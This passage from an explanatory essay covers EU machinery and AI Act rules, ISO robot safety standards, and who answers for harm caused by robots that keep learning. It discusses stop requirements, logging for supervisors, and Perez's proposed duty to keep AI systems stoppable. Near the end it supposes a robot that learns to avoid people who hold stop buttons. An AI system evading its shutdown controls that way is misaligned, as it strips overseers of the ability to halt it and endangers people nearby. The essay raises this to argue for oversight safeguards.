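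Two requirements would help supervisors. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. This could be difficult if nobody wrote down its goals. Its software safety systems must also allow data on their decisions to be recorded. This data must be kept for a year, and a record of safety-software versions must be kept for five years. However, these records are kept only to prove compliance when an authority asks, so a supervisor who wants to read logs every week needs a separate arrangement.

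The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would also have applied its detailed requirements for high-risk systems directly to some of these robots. In July 2026, the EU instead required the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland lists risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents among the subjects they must cover. Robots may therefore come under the machinery regulation without these additions for up to about 18 months after January 2027.

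The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. Defining one is the hardest part of designing the stop for a humanoid on a staircase.

### What the standards add

Technical standards fill in much of the detail. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025, which covers the robot in one part and its installation in another. Its functional-safety requirements concern protective functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. In practice, a learned policy can plan an arm's movements as long as these functions work regardless of what it commands. Using a network to perform one of these functions would require evidence that it is reliable, which the Siemens engineers lacked for their balancing policy.

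BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that the standards for driverless trucks and non-industrial robots do not fill the gap for balancing robots in factories. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill it. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from ISS, Serbia's standards body. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft, and a second part on installing the robots was still to follow. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The ISO draft's scope depends on whether a robot needs active control to stay upright, and does not distinguish between policies that are written by hand, learned and then frozen, or still learning.

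| | Fixed rule | Frozen policy | Policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment and general safety requirements | The same, and possibly an outside assessment if it performs a safety function | The same, plus a defined task and movement space, records and correction at all times; an outside assessment if it performs a safety function |
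| AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Probably none | Apply if it is a high-risk AI system | Apply if it is a high-risk AI system |
| ISO 10218, revised in 2025 | Protective functions must be reliable | They must work whatever the policy commands | They must still work after every change |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft only | Draft only | Draft only |

### Who answers for what a robot learns

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's actions only if they can know and control what it does. Suppose a homeostatic robot learns, after it is put into use, to wait across a dark doorway beside its dock, and someone trips over it. The manufacturer did not program this, the owner did not order it, and neither could have predicted it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn, which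 he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing each accident. The owner of a guard dog cannot predict when it will bite, but knows that dogs bite. A manufacturer that lets a heavy robot keep learning around people knows that it will sometimes do unexpected things, and decides to sell it anyway. The argument is convincing for familiar kinds of harm, such as tripping or crushing someone, but less so for dangers that no reasonable manufacturer would have thought of.

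Another reply is that injured people can be compensated without deciding who is to blame. European product liability law already makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if nobody proves that they were careless. The injured person still has to show a defect, which may be difficult if the robot learned as its designers intended. Compensation also leaves open Matthias's moral question of whether anyone deserves blame for the injury.

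Matthias's argument fits a robot that keeps learning much better than a frozen one. The manufacturer of a frozen robot tested the same network that later hurt someone, so it is fair to ask why the tests missed the problem. If the robot learned the behaviour in service, the manufacturer chose how it would learn and within what bounds, the owner chose where it would work, and a supervisor may have ignored a warning in the log. Each can answer for their own decision, but perhaps none of them did enough wrong to account for the whole injury. The machinery regulation leaves a similar gap, because it requires manufacturers to assess a robot's intended evolution only for hazards that are foreseeable when they sell it.

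Perez proposes a duty that depends less on foresight. People would have to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at every site where someone could halt it. Authorities could order an emergency interruption of the infrastructure it runs on, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Perez also wants safeguards for when a stop fails. He surveyed 40 legal and governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven.

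He also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped a system that caused physical harm, the missing element was usually the technical means to do so. Two language models classified the incidents, and the proposal is mainly about AI agents, so the numbers are weak evidence about robots.

The duty helps with Matthias's problem because a manufacturer does not need to know everything a robot will learn to test whether people can stop it. If they cannot, the manufacturer is responsible for that failure even if the harm was unexpected. The duty would not help with a fall that lasts less than a second, however, and stopping a humanoid can injure the person next to it. Perez recognises the same risk with escalators, where an unnecessary stop can hurt riders.

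A robot that keeps learning could also satisfy such a duty when it is sold and fail it a year later. The machinery regulation already requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone gives the command, but a robot that had learned to avoid people with stop buttons would still comply. To remain able to stop the robot, its owner would have to repeat the stop tests as its policy changed and check that someone could still reach the robot or its controls in time.
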